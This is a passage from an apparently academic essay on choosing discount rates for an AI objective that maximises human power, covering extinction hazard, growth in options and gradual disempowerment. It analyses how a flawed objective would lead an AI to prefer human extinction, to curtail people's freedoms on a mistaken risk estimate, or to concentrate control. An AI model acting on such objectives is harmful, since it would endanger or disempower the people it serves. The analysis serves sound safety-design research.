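Such ties add to the concern we owe everyone. As the tie weakens, the addition shrinks towards zero, but the basic concern remains. Parfit concluded that partiality should never lead us to care less about a distant descendant than about a stranger alive today. Mogensen shows how quickly a constant rate breaks this rule. At 1.5% a year, a person living 500 years from now has 1/1,710 of the weight of someone alive today. To justify that by kinship, we would have to think that a benefit to one of our own people outweighs the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers. Lloyd, who believes in discounting for time, also rejects a constant rate. If weights keep falling towards zero, at some distance in the future a billion lives count for less than one life today, which he finds extremely implausible.

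Suppose the AI gives every person a basic weight of 1, plus a bonus that starts at 1 for people alive now and halves with each 25-year generation. The table compares this scheme with a constant discount rate that gives the same weight after one generation. All weights are relative to the weight of people alive today.

| Years from now | Bonus that halves each generation | Constant rate of about 1.1% a year |
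|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75% | 75% |
| 50 | 63% | 56% |
| 100 | 53% | 32% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.3% |

Under the weights in either column, the woman in the bunker should save the smaller town, so we can't use intuitions about the next seventy years to determine which column is correct. Over 500 years, the weights differ by a factor of more than 150. An argument from partiality supports the middle column, but a constant γ_r produces the weights in the right column.

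Weights that level off have a drawback, because an AI that restarts them at each moment will change its plans. With the bonus above, an AI deciding in 2026 would rather protect 1,100 people in 2151 than 1,000 people in 2126. In 2126, it would switch to protecting the 1,000, because they would then be alive and have the full bonus. It could avoid this by tying the bonus permanently to the people alive in 2026, but long after those people had died, it would still favour the generations closest to them.

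Lloyd and Mogensen both accept changes of plan. Lloyd gives the example of a man who sets up a charity to support his wife's work as an archaeologist, knowing that she will die and that he will later marry a cancer researcher. His obligations will change, so he may have reason now to bind his later self. Mogensen thinks it is reasonable to demand consistency over time from one person but not from a society, whose members change and have different loyalties. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* finds that Callender's arguments support at least the conclusion that anyone who considers a preference for nearer goods rational should also accept preferences that shift with time. Changes of plan are harder to accept in an AI than in a society, because people who have to rely on the AI's plans would suffer when it reversed them.

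### Whether an AI may share people's partiality

Even if people may favour those close to them, an AI that serves everyone has no children of its own to favour. It could only act on the partiality of the people it serves, who are close to different people. Mogensen observes that, for many people in rich countries, the present and future inhabitants of poor countries are equally strangers. An AI acting for such a person would have no kinship-based reason to help a poor country's present population rather than its future one.

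Mogensen answers by considering the living as a group. Suppose two mothers each have a child who is drowning, a stranger is drowning too, and together the mothers can save two of the three. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, everyone alive today may together have reason to put the next generation first, because between them they are its parents. Mogensen suggests this standpoint for decisions that concern the whole world, including those about risks from AI. It would also fit an AI that acts for all of humanity.

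Taking this standpoint doesn't justify a steeper discount, even though humanity as a whole has no living strangers to compare with its descendants. Mogensen points out that this absence is an accident. If we discovered human beings on another planet, we would have to decide how much more our own welfare should count than theirs, and our distant descendants should get at least as much weight as these strangers.

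He also distinguishes the partiality that morality requires from the larger amount that it permits. A parent may buy an expensive present for a child instead of giving the money to a charity for children in extreme poverty, but has no duty to do so. An AI that favoured the living as far as morality permits would be using a permission that belongs to them, and they may not want to use it. A small bonus for nearer generations may be a duty, but anything above that should depend on a decision by the people the AI acts for.

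An AI may also cause harm itself, and philosophers disagree about whether special ties matter in such cases. Parfit held that they make no difference when we inflict grave harm on someone. Mogensen disagrees, because most of us would think it worse to divert a runaway trolley onto our own child than onto a stranger. But the example only supports extra protection for those close to us. The stranger keeps the full protection that everyone has, whereas under a constant discount rate, people far enough in the future would lose it.

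### What people and experts say

Since an AI for human power is meant to serve people, a designer might adopt the impatience people show in their own choices, but that impatience can vary with the timing of the rewards and with people's circumstances. Callender describes a common pattern in experiments, where people take $100 now over $120 in a week but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. No constant rate fits both choices. In a study in rural Nigeria that Callender cites, researchers gave people the same choices at two times, and 43.4% changed their minds. Among those whose original answers had fitted a constant rate, changing their minds was associated with a shortage of cash. An AI that learned its δ from such choices could mistake poverty for a lack of interest in the future.

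Impatience about one's own rewards is also a poor guide to how much someone cares about later generations. Lloyd reports a survey by Jacobs and Matthews in which people who were more impatient about their own rewards discounted less when they judged public policies. Another study he cites found no relation between this personal impatience and support for four policies with long-term benefits.

Direct questions about other people's lives give mixed results. In Frederick's survey, 80% of respondents preferred a policy that saved 100 lives in each of three generations to one that saved 300 now and none later. But 54% chose to save 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years rather than 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the second programme saved ten more people. Someone who considers only the number and timing of deaths would need a δ above about 0.8% a year to make that choice. Lloyd suggests that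 the 80% result may reflect a preference for equality between generations, which is compatible with some discounting. Arrow mentions a survey by Cropper, Aydede and Portney whose respondents gave nearly the same weight to benefits in one hundred and in two hundred years. Weights that level off can produce this pattern, but a constant rate can do so only if it is close to zero.

Leading economists disagree as well. In their work on climate change, William Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5% a year and Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, but Stern's figure accounts only for the chance of human extinction, so it is a hazard rate and his δ is zero. Robert Solow, whom Arrow quotes, thought we should act as if δ were zero when we decide as a society.

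A designer can use opinion surveys to learn which discount rates people would accept from an AI that acts for them, and a public body may have good reason to stay within that range. But surveys can't establish that power matters less morally because it comes later, and they can't include the future people whose power would be discounted. A respondent who chooses a 1% rate may also be thinking of extinction or economic growth, which the AI's objective accounts for elsewhere.

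A designer who wants to follow expert opinion also has to decide how to combine the experts' recommendations. Suppose half of them recommend 0% and the other half 3%. If she averages the rates, she gets 1.5%, which none of them recommended, and human power in two hundred years gets 5% of its present weight. If she instead averages the weights that the two rates imply, it gets 50%. This average weight never falls below one half, however distant the future, because half the experts would never reduce the weight.

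## Discounting for the chance that humanity or its control will not last

A designer who doesn't value human power less just because it comes later can still have a reason to discount it. Humanity may go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before an AI's investments produce benefits, and options that nobody can use are worth nothing. Evidence can show that a discount for these dangers is too high or too low.

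### From a yearly risk to a discount

Suppose humanity faces an extinction risk of μ per year, which stays the same however long people have already survived. If we divide each year into n equal periods with a risk of μ/n each, the chance of getting through t years is (1 − μ/n)^(nt). As the periods get shorter, this approaches e^(−μt). Let human power in year t have the value V_t if people are still alive, and let a year without people have the value 0. The expected value of that year is then

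$$e^{-\mu t}\cdot V_t + (1-e^{-\mu t})\cdot 0 = e^{-\mu t}\,V_t$$

Discounting V_t at the rate μ gives the same result. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, power a hundred years from now keeps 90% of its weight, and at 1% it keeps 37%. If every year with people in it has the same value, the whole future is worth 1/μ such years. At 1% that is 100 years, which is also how long humanity would last on average.

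V_t has to be the value of power in futures where people survive. If a forecast for 2200 already averages in the futures where nobody is left, multiplying it by the probability of survival counts extinction twice. The calculation also assumes that an empty world is worth less than an inhabited one, which Heitzig and Potham's formula doesn't guarantee.

### Official rates

Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, from his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, implies a 9.5% chance of extinction per century. The review found this high, because humanity would have been remarkably lucky to survive so long at such a risk. At that rate, our species' chance of surviving its roughly 300,000 years so far would have been e^(−300), which is practically zero. The figure is therefore plausible only if most of the danger is recent and comes from people's own technology.

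The British government has used a rate ten times as high. Until a revision in October 2026, HM Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, *The Green Book* (2013), prescribed a standard discount rate of 3.5%. One percentage point of this, called L, was an allowance for catastrophic risk. *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives natural disasters unconnected with the project as an example of what L covers, and adds a small premium because public projects tend to bring the most benefit when people are already doing well. If L had instead been a forecast of extinction, it would have implied a 63% chance that humanity dies out within a century.

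The Treasury commissioned Freeman and Groom to review the rate. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) found that L mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, without separating their contributions. They recommended keeping the 1% but justifying it instead as a premium for benefits that rise and fall with the economy. They would account for obsolescence when forecasting a project's benefits and leave individual mortality out of the rate. The government has since cut the standard rate to 3%, the total they proposed, and accepted 15 of their 23 recommendations in full (University of York, 2026). On their interpretation, the 1% doesn't measure how likely humanity is to survive, so a designer can't use it as a value for μ.

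The risk of disasters that people would survive is a reason to lower the discount rate rather than raise it. Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point from the risk-free rate because saved resources would be especially valuable in a disaster. They recommend 1.5% instead of 3% for projects whose benefits come mainly in bad times, such as preparing for pandemics.

The curvature in Heitzig and Potham's objective has the same effect. At η = 1, one more option lowers the penalty by 1/72 for someone who has eight options and by 1/2 for someone who has only one. If people with eight options face a 5% chance of a disaster that leaves them with one each, an extra option that outlasts the disaster is worth 2.75 times as much as it would be without the danger. A 5% chance of extinction makes the same option worth 5% less. A designer who puts both dangers into a single positive μ therefore lowers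 the value of future options in response to the survivable disaster, when that danger should raise it.

### Turning forecasts about AI into rates

Forecasters usually state the risk from AI as a probability p over T years. A constant annual hazard rate of −ln(1 − p)/T gives the same probability. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a one in ten chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years. The table converts these estimates to hazard rates and adds a more pessimistic one.

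| Forecast | Hazard per year | Weight of power in 100 years if the hazard stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within a century (Ord) | 0.11% | 90% |
| 10% within thirty years (Hinton, low) | 0.35% | 70% |
| 20% within thirty years (Hinton, high) | 0.74% | 48% |
| 10% within a decade | 1.05% | 35% |

Three of the four forecasts give the same probability, but their yearly rates differ by a factor of ten, so a forecast without a date is of little use for estimating μ. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". This would be a hazard of 2.9% a year over ten years, or 0.29% a year over a hundred. If "badly" includes outcomes from which people recover, only part of the 25% belongs in μ.

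All these figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against past cases. A designer should treat the hazard as unknown and work with several possible values.

### When nobody knows the hazard

Suppose someone choosing a discount rate thinks the annual risk of human extinction is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. She needs the chance that people will still be alive in a given year, which is the average of the survival probabilities for that year under the two risks. Discounting at the average annual risk of 1.05% would be a mistake.

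| Years from now | Survival odds at 0.1% | Survival odds at 2% | Average | Constant rate with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 82% | 90% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 90% | 14% | 52% | 0.65% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.005% | 30% | 0.24% |

The effective rate falls over time because continued survival is evidence that the hazard is low. If people are still here in a hundred years, the chance that they live in the safer of the two worlds will have risen from 50% to 87%, and the expected hazard for the following year will be 0.35%. If the designer put a constant 1.05% into γ_r instead, power five hundred years from now would get about 0.5% of the weight of power today, rather than 30%.

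The effective rate falls over time only if the hazard is persistently high or persistently low. If the hazard were 0.1% in some years and 2% in others, at random, surviving would be no evidence about the hazard in later years, and the effective rate would stay at about 1.05%. Freeman and Groom find something similar for economic growth. Ordinary fluctuations in British consumption since 1830 give little reason for discount rates to decline over time, but uncertainty about the future long-run growth rate is a reason. On that basis, they let the risk-free rate fall by 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years.

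Averaging the weights of experts who disagree about pure time preference also produces a declining rate, but the designer has to choose how to average them. When the decline comes from an unknown hazard, the averaging rule follows from probability theory. This decline also does not make the AI reverse its plans. An AI in 2126 will know that people have survived until then, and will give later years the same relative weights that it planned for that case in 2026. The designer has to describe both possible hazards in the world model to get this behaviour, because γ_r allows only one constant rate.

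### A danger that passes

The hazard may also change. Some writers think humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it has dangerous technology but has not yet learned to control it. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year for the next fifty years and 0.01% a year afterwards. The chance of surviving the first fifty years is 61%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is 55%, compared with 0.005% under a constant 1% hazard.

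If someone expects a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within a decade and no danger after that, power a hundred years from now should keep 90% of its weight. The 35% in the first table applies only if every later decade is just as dangerous.

Reducing danger now is also far more valuable if the danger is temporary. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year and an AI could halve it for the next fifty years. If the hazard then returns to 1% permanently, halving it raises humanity's expected future from 100 to 122 years. If the hazard instead falls to 0.01% after the fifty years, the expected future rises from about 6,100 to 7,800 years, a gain nearly eighty times as large.

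Much depends on why the danger would pass. It might pass if people learn to build AI systems that they can reliably control, or if they settle in places that one disaster can't reach. But new technology may keep bringing new dangers, so the hazard could stay at 1% or rise. A designer can give each possibility a probability in the world model, but she can't settle which will happen by picking a value for γ_r.

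### When the AI can change the risk

If nothing the AI does affects the chance of extinction, it makes almost no difference whether that chance is included in the discount rate or in the world model. Whatever the world is like after extinction, it adds the same amount to the score of every action, so this amount cancels when the AI compares two actions. The comparison then depends only on the part of the future with people in it, weighted by the probability that humanity survives that long.

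The cancellation is exact for the ranking of actions at ρ = 1. But Heitzig and Potham's AI chooses actions at random, with better actions more likely, and the odds between two actions depend on the ratio of their total penalties. Suppose the penalties from years with people add up to 5 under plan A and 10 under plan B, and β_r is 5. The odds of choosing A over B are then 32 to 1. If the world model also contains an unavoidable extinction that adds 60 to both totals, the odds drop to about 1.4 to 1. A designer who moves the hazard from γ_r into the world model therefore has to raise β_r to keep the AI as likely to choose the better plan.

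When the AI can influence the risk, for example by helping to detect pandemics early, writing a fixed hazard into γ_r leaves out the value of reducing it. With δ = 0, a constant stream of power is worth 100 years of power at a hazard of 1% a year and 200 at 0.5%, so halving the hazard doubles the value of the future. Even a small δ hides part of this gain. At δ = 1%, halving the hazard raises the value by only a third, from 50 to 67 years.

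Freeman and Groom likewise advise against relying on standard discounting for irreversible outcomes such as extinction. They recommend real options methods, which count the value of waiting to learn more before taking an irreversible step. Suppose a new technology would make every later year 10% more valuable but has a 5% chance of killing everyone if adopted, and ten years of research would show whether it is deadly. With a background hazard of 1% a year, never adopting it is worth 100 years and adopting it now is worth 104.5. Waiting for the research and adopting only if the technology is safe is worth 108.6. An AI that compared only adopting now with never adopting would adopt now, taking a 5% risk of extinction that it could have avoided by waiting for the research.

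Economists face the same problem with natural resources. Some would protect these by lowering the discount rate, but *Green Book Discount Rate Review: Technical Annexes* objects that this changes the weight of all later effects without identifying what needs protection. In its example of an economy that lives off an exhaustible resource, consumption eventually falls towards zero whether the discount rate is 3% or 1%. The review recommends checking the state of the resource directly. The equivalent for an AI would be a limit on how much any action may add to the risk of extinction, whatever the discount rate.

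If the hazard is put into the world model, the AI acts on an estimate of the danger that may be wrong. With δ = 0, an AI that believed it could permanently cut a 1% hazard to 0.9% would accept a loss of up to 10% of the value of people's power in every year to do so. If it overestimated the danger, it might take away people's freedom to travel or do research for no benefit. Heitzig and Potham warn that flawed training could produce a world model that is convenient but inaccurate. A designer who doesn't trust the model's estimates of extinction risk could use outside forecasts instead, or forbid the AI to reduce anyone's present power below a set level. Moving the hazard into γ_r would also prevent such overreactions, but only by making the AI indifferent to the danger.

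### What an empty world scores

Even if the world model includes the hazard, the AI will avoid extinction only if extinction scores badly. Heitzig and Potham's objective sums penalties over time. The penalties are never below zero, and zero represents unlimited power, because an axiom requires that adding a final moment in which everyone has infinite power leave the score unchanged. But Heitzig and Potham calculate the penalty at each moment from a sum with one term per person, and that sum is also zero when there are no people. An empty world therefore scores as well as one in which everybody is all-powerful. The version they published in 2025 has the same property, because it adds up rewards that are negative whenever there are people.

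Suppose the world contains one person with ten effective options. With η = 1, the penalty is 0.1 per step, and with γ_r = 0.99, the total penalty if the person survives forever is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The score is −log₂ 10, or about −3.3 bits. The table compares this with futures in which the person dies after ten steps. The designer chooses how the AI counts the time after the death.

| After the first ten steps | Total penalty | Score in bits |
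|---|---|---|
| The person lives on with ten options | 10 | −3.3 |
| The person dies and the AI stops counting them | 0.96 | +0.1 |
| The person dies, and the AI counts one last step at zero power | 1.86 | −0.9 |
| The person dies, and the AI counts every later step at zero power | 91 | −6.5 |

If the AI stops counting people once they die, it prefers extinction to survival, and prefers extinction to come as early as possible. Counting them at zero power for a single step doesn't solve the problem, so the penalties have to continue for as long as they could otherwise have lived.

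The penalties for the dead also have to be large enough. Zero bits corresponds to one effective option and a penalty of 1, and Heitzig and Potham's requirements for the list of goals ensure that a living person's power never falls below zero bits. An AI that counts the dead at zero bits is thus indifferent between extinction and a world where people live on without any choice. A designer who thinks that survival matters apart from choice would have to give the dead a higher penalty, such as 2.

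The problem can arise even when only one person dies. Doubling the number of equally powerful people lowers the aggregate by one bit, so the aggregate rises by one bit if one of two such people dies and the AI stops counting her. One remedy is to give the model a fixed number of places for people, with a penalty of 1 for each empty place. With ξ and η both set to 1, a person with N effective options has a penalty of 1/N, so filling an empty place with such a person reduces the total penalty by 1 − 1/N.

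Economists solve the same problem by adding a constant to the value of being alive. They often measure the value of consumption c by −1/c, which is always negative, so death, valued at zero, would rank above any life. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones adds a constant large enough to make a year of life worth six times a year's consumption. The 1 in 1 − 1/N does the same for power, making a year of life worth N − 1 times as much as a proportional increase in options. For someone with seven options, this equals Jones's figure of six.

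Jones then asks how long people should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If the value of consumption, c, grows with its logarithm, they should use it for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value follows −1/c, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. In the objective for human power, a plain sum of bits corresponds to the logarithm, and the version with η = 1 corresponds to −1/c. A designer who chooses η therefore also chooses how much extinction risk the AI will take to give people more options.

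With the constant in place, the extinction risk an AI would accept to double people's options depends on how many they already have. At η = 1, it would accept a 5% chance of immediate extinction to double their options permanently from ten to twenty, but only a 0.05% chance to double them from 1,000 to 2,000.

However, this remedy gives the AI a reason to fill empty places by adding people. A hundred people with 0.1 bits each improve the total by 6.7, while seven people with 3 bits each improve it by 6.1. The AI would therefore prefer the hundred, who have almost no choice in anything. Philosophers have long argued about similar results for welfare, and Heitzig and Potham expect their objective to raise problems of population ethics when it covers very large groups. A designer could avoid this comparison by fixing the population size when the AI evaluates its plans, so that only an early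 death leaves a place empty. The AI would then have no reason to prefer a larger or smaller population.

### Loss of control and failure of the AI

People who permanently lose control of their future still count in the objective. Suppose the person in the example survives but has only two options from the tenth step onwards. The penalty is then 0.5 per step and the score is about −5.5 bits, between the −3.3 for continued power and the −6.5 for a death that the AI keeps counting. Applying a hazard discount here would treat this person as if they no longer existed, so the AI would have no incentive to prepare anything that could make their later life freer.

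The discount is correct only if the AI's earlier choices make no difference to people after they have lost control. That could happen if a hostile system took over everything and undid all earlier preparations. The discount would be wrong if people who had learned useful skills, or who owned land and tools, kept more options than others under the new regime. Such differences may last for centuries, so the world model should represent the loss of control as a state in which people still have some power. It should also include gradual losses that people can reverse in its forecast of how power grows or shrinks.

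A third kind of event is failure of the AI, and discounting for it has almost the opposite effect of what people need. When the AI stops working, everyone is still there, but those who relied on it have suddenly lost much of their power. To guard against dependence on the AI, Heitzig and Potham use a world model in which the AI may stop acting at any step, temporarily or permanently, with a probability above 1 − γ_r.

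Suppose an AI can either do people's work for them or teach them to do it. Doing the work gives each person 20 options while the AI runs but only 2 once it stops. Teaching gives each person 10 options while it runs and 5 afterwards. With η = 1, γ_r = 0.99 and no possibility of failure, the total penalty per person is 5 for doing the work and 10 for teaching, so the AI does the work. Now add a 2% chance of permanent failure at each step. The discounted weights of all steps sum to 100, of which on average 34 now falls before the failure and 66 after it. The total penalty becomes 35 for doing the work and 17 for teaching, so the AI teaches. If the designer had instead included the 2% in γ_r, the totals would have been 1.7 and 3.4, and the AI would still do the work.

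The condition that the failure rate should exceed 1 − γ_r makes sense because about half of the total weight falls after the failure when the two are equal, and more than half does at higher failure rates. But it is a rule of thumb. In this example, the AI already switches to teaching at a failure rate of 0.17% per step, well below the rule's 1% threshold.

Heitzig and Potham reverse the sign of the score for the case where the AI becomes permanently corrupt. The AI then plans as if its corrupt successor would try to minimise human power. This gives the AI a reason not to become the only system that can run a country's electricity grid, because the corrupt successor would inherit that control. The method works only at ρ = 1.

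How much the hedge against failure restricts the AI depends on the discount rate. With daily steps and γ_r = 0.99, the rule makes the AI plan for a breakdown within about 100 days, so it would avoid long projects that only it could finish. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, any assumed failure rate above 0.1% a year satisfies the rule. A designer could then use a realistic estimate, because 0.1% a year means about one breakdown in a thousand years, and few machines are that reliable.

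## Discounting because extra power is worth less to people who have more

If people's power grows over the coming decades, an option that an AI gives them later will do less good than the same option today, because an extra option matters less to someone who has 200 than to someone who has two. In economists' discount rates, this growth term is often larger than the term for pure time preference.

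### From consumption to power

*Discounting and Relative Prices* (Hoel and Sterner, 2006) derives the discount rate from how much extra consumption next year would make up for giving up one unit now. Suppose that whenever consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by α%. The rate is then δ + αg, where δ is the discount for lateness alone and g is the growth rate of consumption. In the paper's example, δ is 1%, α is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2.5% a year, which gives a rate of 4.75%, of which 3.75 points come from growth.

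In Heitzig and Potham's objective, a moment in which a person has N effective options has the value −N^(−η). One more option adds about ηN^(−η−1). If N grows at the rate g, this added value falls by (1+η)g a year, so the discount rate on an option is (1+η)g, with 1+η in place of α. One more bit of power doubles the number of options and adds value proportional to N^(−η), so the discount rate on a bit is only ηg. If value instead rose linearly with the number of bits, the discount rate would be g on an option and zero on a bit. The formulas with η assume ξ = 1. For other values of ξ, ξη replaces η if everyone's power grows at the same rate.

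Suppose people gain one bit every ten years. Their options then double each decade, so g is 6.9% a year with continuous compounding. At η = 1, the discount is 13.9% a year on an option and 6.9% on a bit.

Over long periods, the discount depends heavily on whether power is measured in options or bits. Teaching someone one extra trade adds a roughly fixed number of options, which fifty years from now will have 1/1,024 of the weight they have today. A reform that doubles people's options adds one bit, which will keep 1/32 of its weight over the same period. Anyone who quotes a growth-based discount rate for human power therefore has to say which unit it applies to. The AI needs neither rate, because it compares whole levels of power.

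### Three shapes for the value of power

Heitzig and Potham narrow down the shape of the curve with an axiom about delay. If everyone had to wait longer for every goal, power at each moment would fall by the same number of bits, and the axiom requires that this leave the ranking of futures unchanged. The only continuous curves that satisfy the axiom are linear or exponential. A linear curve gives a plain sum of bits, so totals over the same number of moments all fall by the same amount. An exponential curve gives a sum of terms that grow or shrink exponentially with bits, so the delay multiplies every term by the same factor.

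The table shows what the three remaining shapes imply if power rises by one bit per decade. The last column compares two years at 3 bits each with one year at 1 bit and one at 5 bits, leaving out γ_r.

| Value of a moment | Yearly discount on an option | Yearly discount on a bit | Preferred pair of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/N (η = 1) | 13.9% | 6.9% | 3 and 3 bits |
| log₂ N (plain sum of bits) | 6.9% | 0% | Either |
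| N (η = −1) | 0% | −6.9% | 1 and 5 bits |

Heitzig and Potham's axioms require a positive η, although they present it as a choice made to even out power over time. One axiom requires that a final moment of infinite power not change the score. This rules out the other two shapes, because such a moment would make their scores infinite. A designer who accepts all the axioms can therefore choose only the size of η.

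In 2025, Heitzig and Potham asked for η above 1 to "limit intertemporal power trading". At η = 1 and ξ = 1, the penalties add up across people and moments, so it doesn't matter whether two people lose power in the same year or in different years. When η is above 1, simultaneous losses count for more than the same losses at different times.

Even η = 1 gives the AI a strong preference for spreading power evenly over time. The AI would be indifferent between two years at 2 bits and a year at 1 bit followed by a year of unlimited power, because both add up to a penalty of ½. At η = 0.5, a second year at about 3.5 bits would make up for a first year at 1 bit. Economists can use savings and insurance to estimate how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. People don't buy and sell power in general, so a designer has to choose η largely by asking which of these tradeoffs seem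 acceptable.

### When people are losing power

The derivation also holds when g is negative. If people lose a bit per decade, the discount rate is −13.9% a year on an option and −6.9% on a bit. An option ten years from now then counts four times as much as one today, because people will have half as many. Hoel and Sterner point out that the discount rate on consumption is also negative if the economy shrinks fast enough to outweigh δ. With δ at 1% and η at 1, the rate on options is negative once their number falls by more than 0.5% a year, or one bit in about 140 years.

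Researchers disagree about whether people will have more or less power in the future. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people could lose influence without any AI system seizing it, and called this gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises their scenario, in which AI replaces workers and takes over economic decisions, AI-made content changes culture, and states run by AI become effective but no longer give citizens a say. People could stay rich throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared".

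*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic argument for gradual disempowerment unconvincing. People will stop earning wages, but if they own the AI systems, they will receive the income from the systems' work. If AI systems earned wages, their owners could keep adding more of them until pay fell to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. AI that does what people want could also increase their control, since it would be more competent than they are and could warn them in time. The essay guesses that a world where all humans lose power despite having AI that does what people want is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims.

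One answer, in the discussion *Also very rough response*, is that ownership on paper may not remain real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Property also depends on a state to enforce it. And someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone in a world without wages can't. Another participant objects that English kings did not lose their power imperceptibly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and Parliament's supporters later overthrew James II. This history shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is weak evidence that the power is lost without a fight.

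This dispute matters less for the discount rate than it seems to. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself predicts that only a small fraction of people will own capital. Suppose 100 people have eight options each, then ninety-nine of them drop to four options while one owner gains enough to have 10,000. The average rises from 8 to 104 options, which looks like rapid growth, but at η = ξ = 1 the total penalty almost doubles, from 12.5 to 24.75. One more option is then worth about four times as much to each of the ninety-nine as it was before. Both camps therefore describe futures in which the rate for most people is negative, unless the owners or the state share the gains widely.

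Jedlička criticizes the scenarios of decline for including only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out protest, regulation and political conflict, which could slow or reverse the loss of influence. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but not a reason to expect influence to grow. Jedlička expects the future to branch in more ways than the scenarios allow.

Data on how people use AI don't yet settle the direction either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for cases where it might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over decisions that should reflect their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between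 late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users who gave ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations higher than average. But Sharma and colleagues looked at whether people's choices were their own, not at how many goals they could attain, so g can't be estimated from their figures. By their definition, for example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars and relies on GPS has lost no power.

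This uncertainty lowers the rate, as the risk of a survivable disaster does. Suppose people have eight options now and are equally likely to gain or lose one bit of power over the next ten years. At η = 1, a small addition to their options will then be worth either a quarter of its present value or four times as much. The average is 2.1 times, which corresponds to a discount rate of about −7.5% a year, even though the best guess is that power stays the same. A 20% chance of decline is enough to cancel the discount that growth would justify over ten years, and a 1.5% chance is enough if the growth or decline would continue for thirty. So someone who is fairly confident that AI will expand what people can do should still not discount future options much, as long as those options would survive the bad outcome.

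### Options that grow scarce while others multiply

People may also gain some kinds of power while losing others. They might be able to travel anywhere and learn anything but have no say in how their town is run. Economists have studied a similar pattern, in which clean water and unspoilt land become scarcer while manufactured goods become more plentiful.

Hoel and Sterner argue that a planner should discount a future environmental loss at r but also raise its value by p, the yearly rise in the scarce good's price relative to other goods. The combined rate is roughly r − p, which is negative if scarcity grows fast enough. The economist Geoffrey Heal notes, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Simple sense about discount rates* (2008), that this can happen even if δ is positive. *An Even Sterner Review* uses the effect to defend the conclusions of Stern's climate review without relying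 on its low discount rate. People who disagree about δ can therefore still agree that a scarce good deserves strong protection.

The size of the effect depends on how well other goods can replace the scarce one. *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023) collects 735 estimates from 396 studies that asked people what they would pay for services from nature. When income is 1% higher, people are willing to pay about 0.6% more. Multiplying this 0.6 by the gap between the growth rates of market goods and these services shows that the services become about 1.7% more valuable each year relative to other goods. Over a hundred years, adjusting for this raises the estimated non-timber value of forests by 40%.

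Heitzig and Potham's measure can miss this kind of scarcity, depending on the list of goals. Suppose a woman can choose among six private lives and between two policies for her town. If the list contains each of these as a separate goal, she has eight options. If her private choices then double and the town is left with only one possible policy, she has 13. Her score rises from 3 to 3.7 bits, even though she has lost her say in public life. If each goal is instead a combination of a private life and a policy, she has 12 options both before (6 × 2) and after (12 × 1), so her score doesn't change.

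With combined goals, each area has its own discount rate. If private options grow by 3% a year and public ones shrink by 3%, then at η = 1 the rate is 3% on a private option and −3% on a public one. With separate goals, one rate applies to both. Separate goals are perfect substitutes, while combined goals have an elasticity of substitution of 1. The figure of 0.6 implies an elasticity between these two, about 1.7, for nature. People may be less willing to accept consumer choice in place of political influence than in place of forests, but we can't learn that from the studies of nature. If substitution is harder still, with an elasticity below 1, the scarce good's share of total value gradually approaches 100%. Hoel and Sterner give the example of an economy in which everything grows except food and water, which soon make up nearly all of its value.

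### Does an extra option really add less?

Economists who study freedom of choice have mostly asked which of two menus offers more freedom. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that the only ranking that satisfies a few simple axioms is by number of options. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom is similar in spirit, because under it only how many goals a person can attain and how reliably matters, not what the goals are. But a ranking doesn't measure how much better the larger menu is. Scoring a menu of N options by N, log₂ N or −1/N gives the same order, so results of this kind can't show that an extra option is worth less to someone who already has more.

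Counting options also gives an eighth brand of toothpaste the same value as the right to leave the country. Later options will add less if people usually get the most important ones first, but they will add more if people in an age of AI get toothpaste first and rights later. The remedy is a better list of goals, since η adjusts only for the number of options.

When people have too many options, part of the decline they notice is a loss of power itself. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses among k options and picks the one she wants with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably she chooses. This probability falls as k grows, and her power is greatest at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 for β = 3 and ζ = 2.

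| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one she wants | Effective options | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 74% | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 19 | 53% | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 17% | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.4 | −1.4 |

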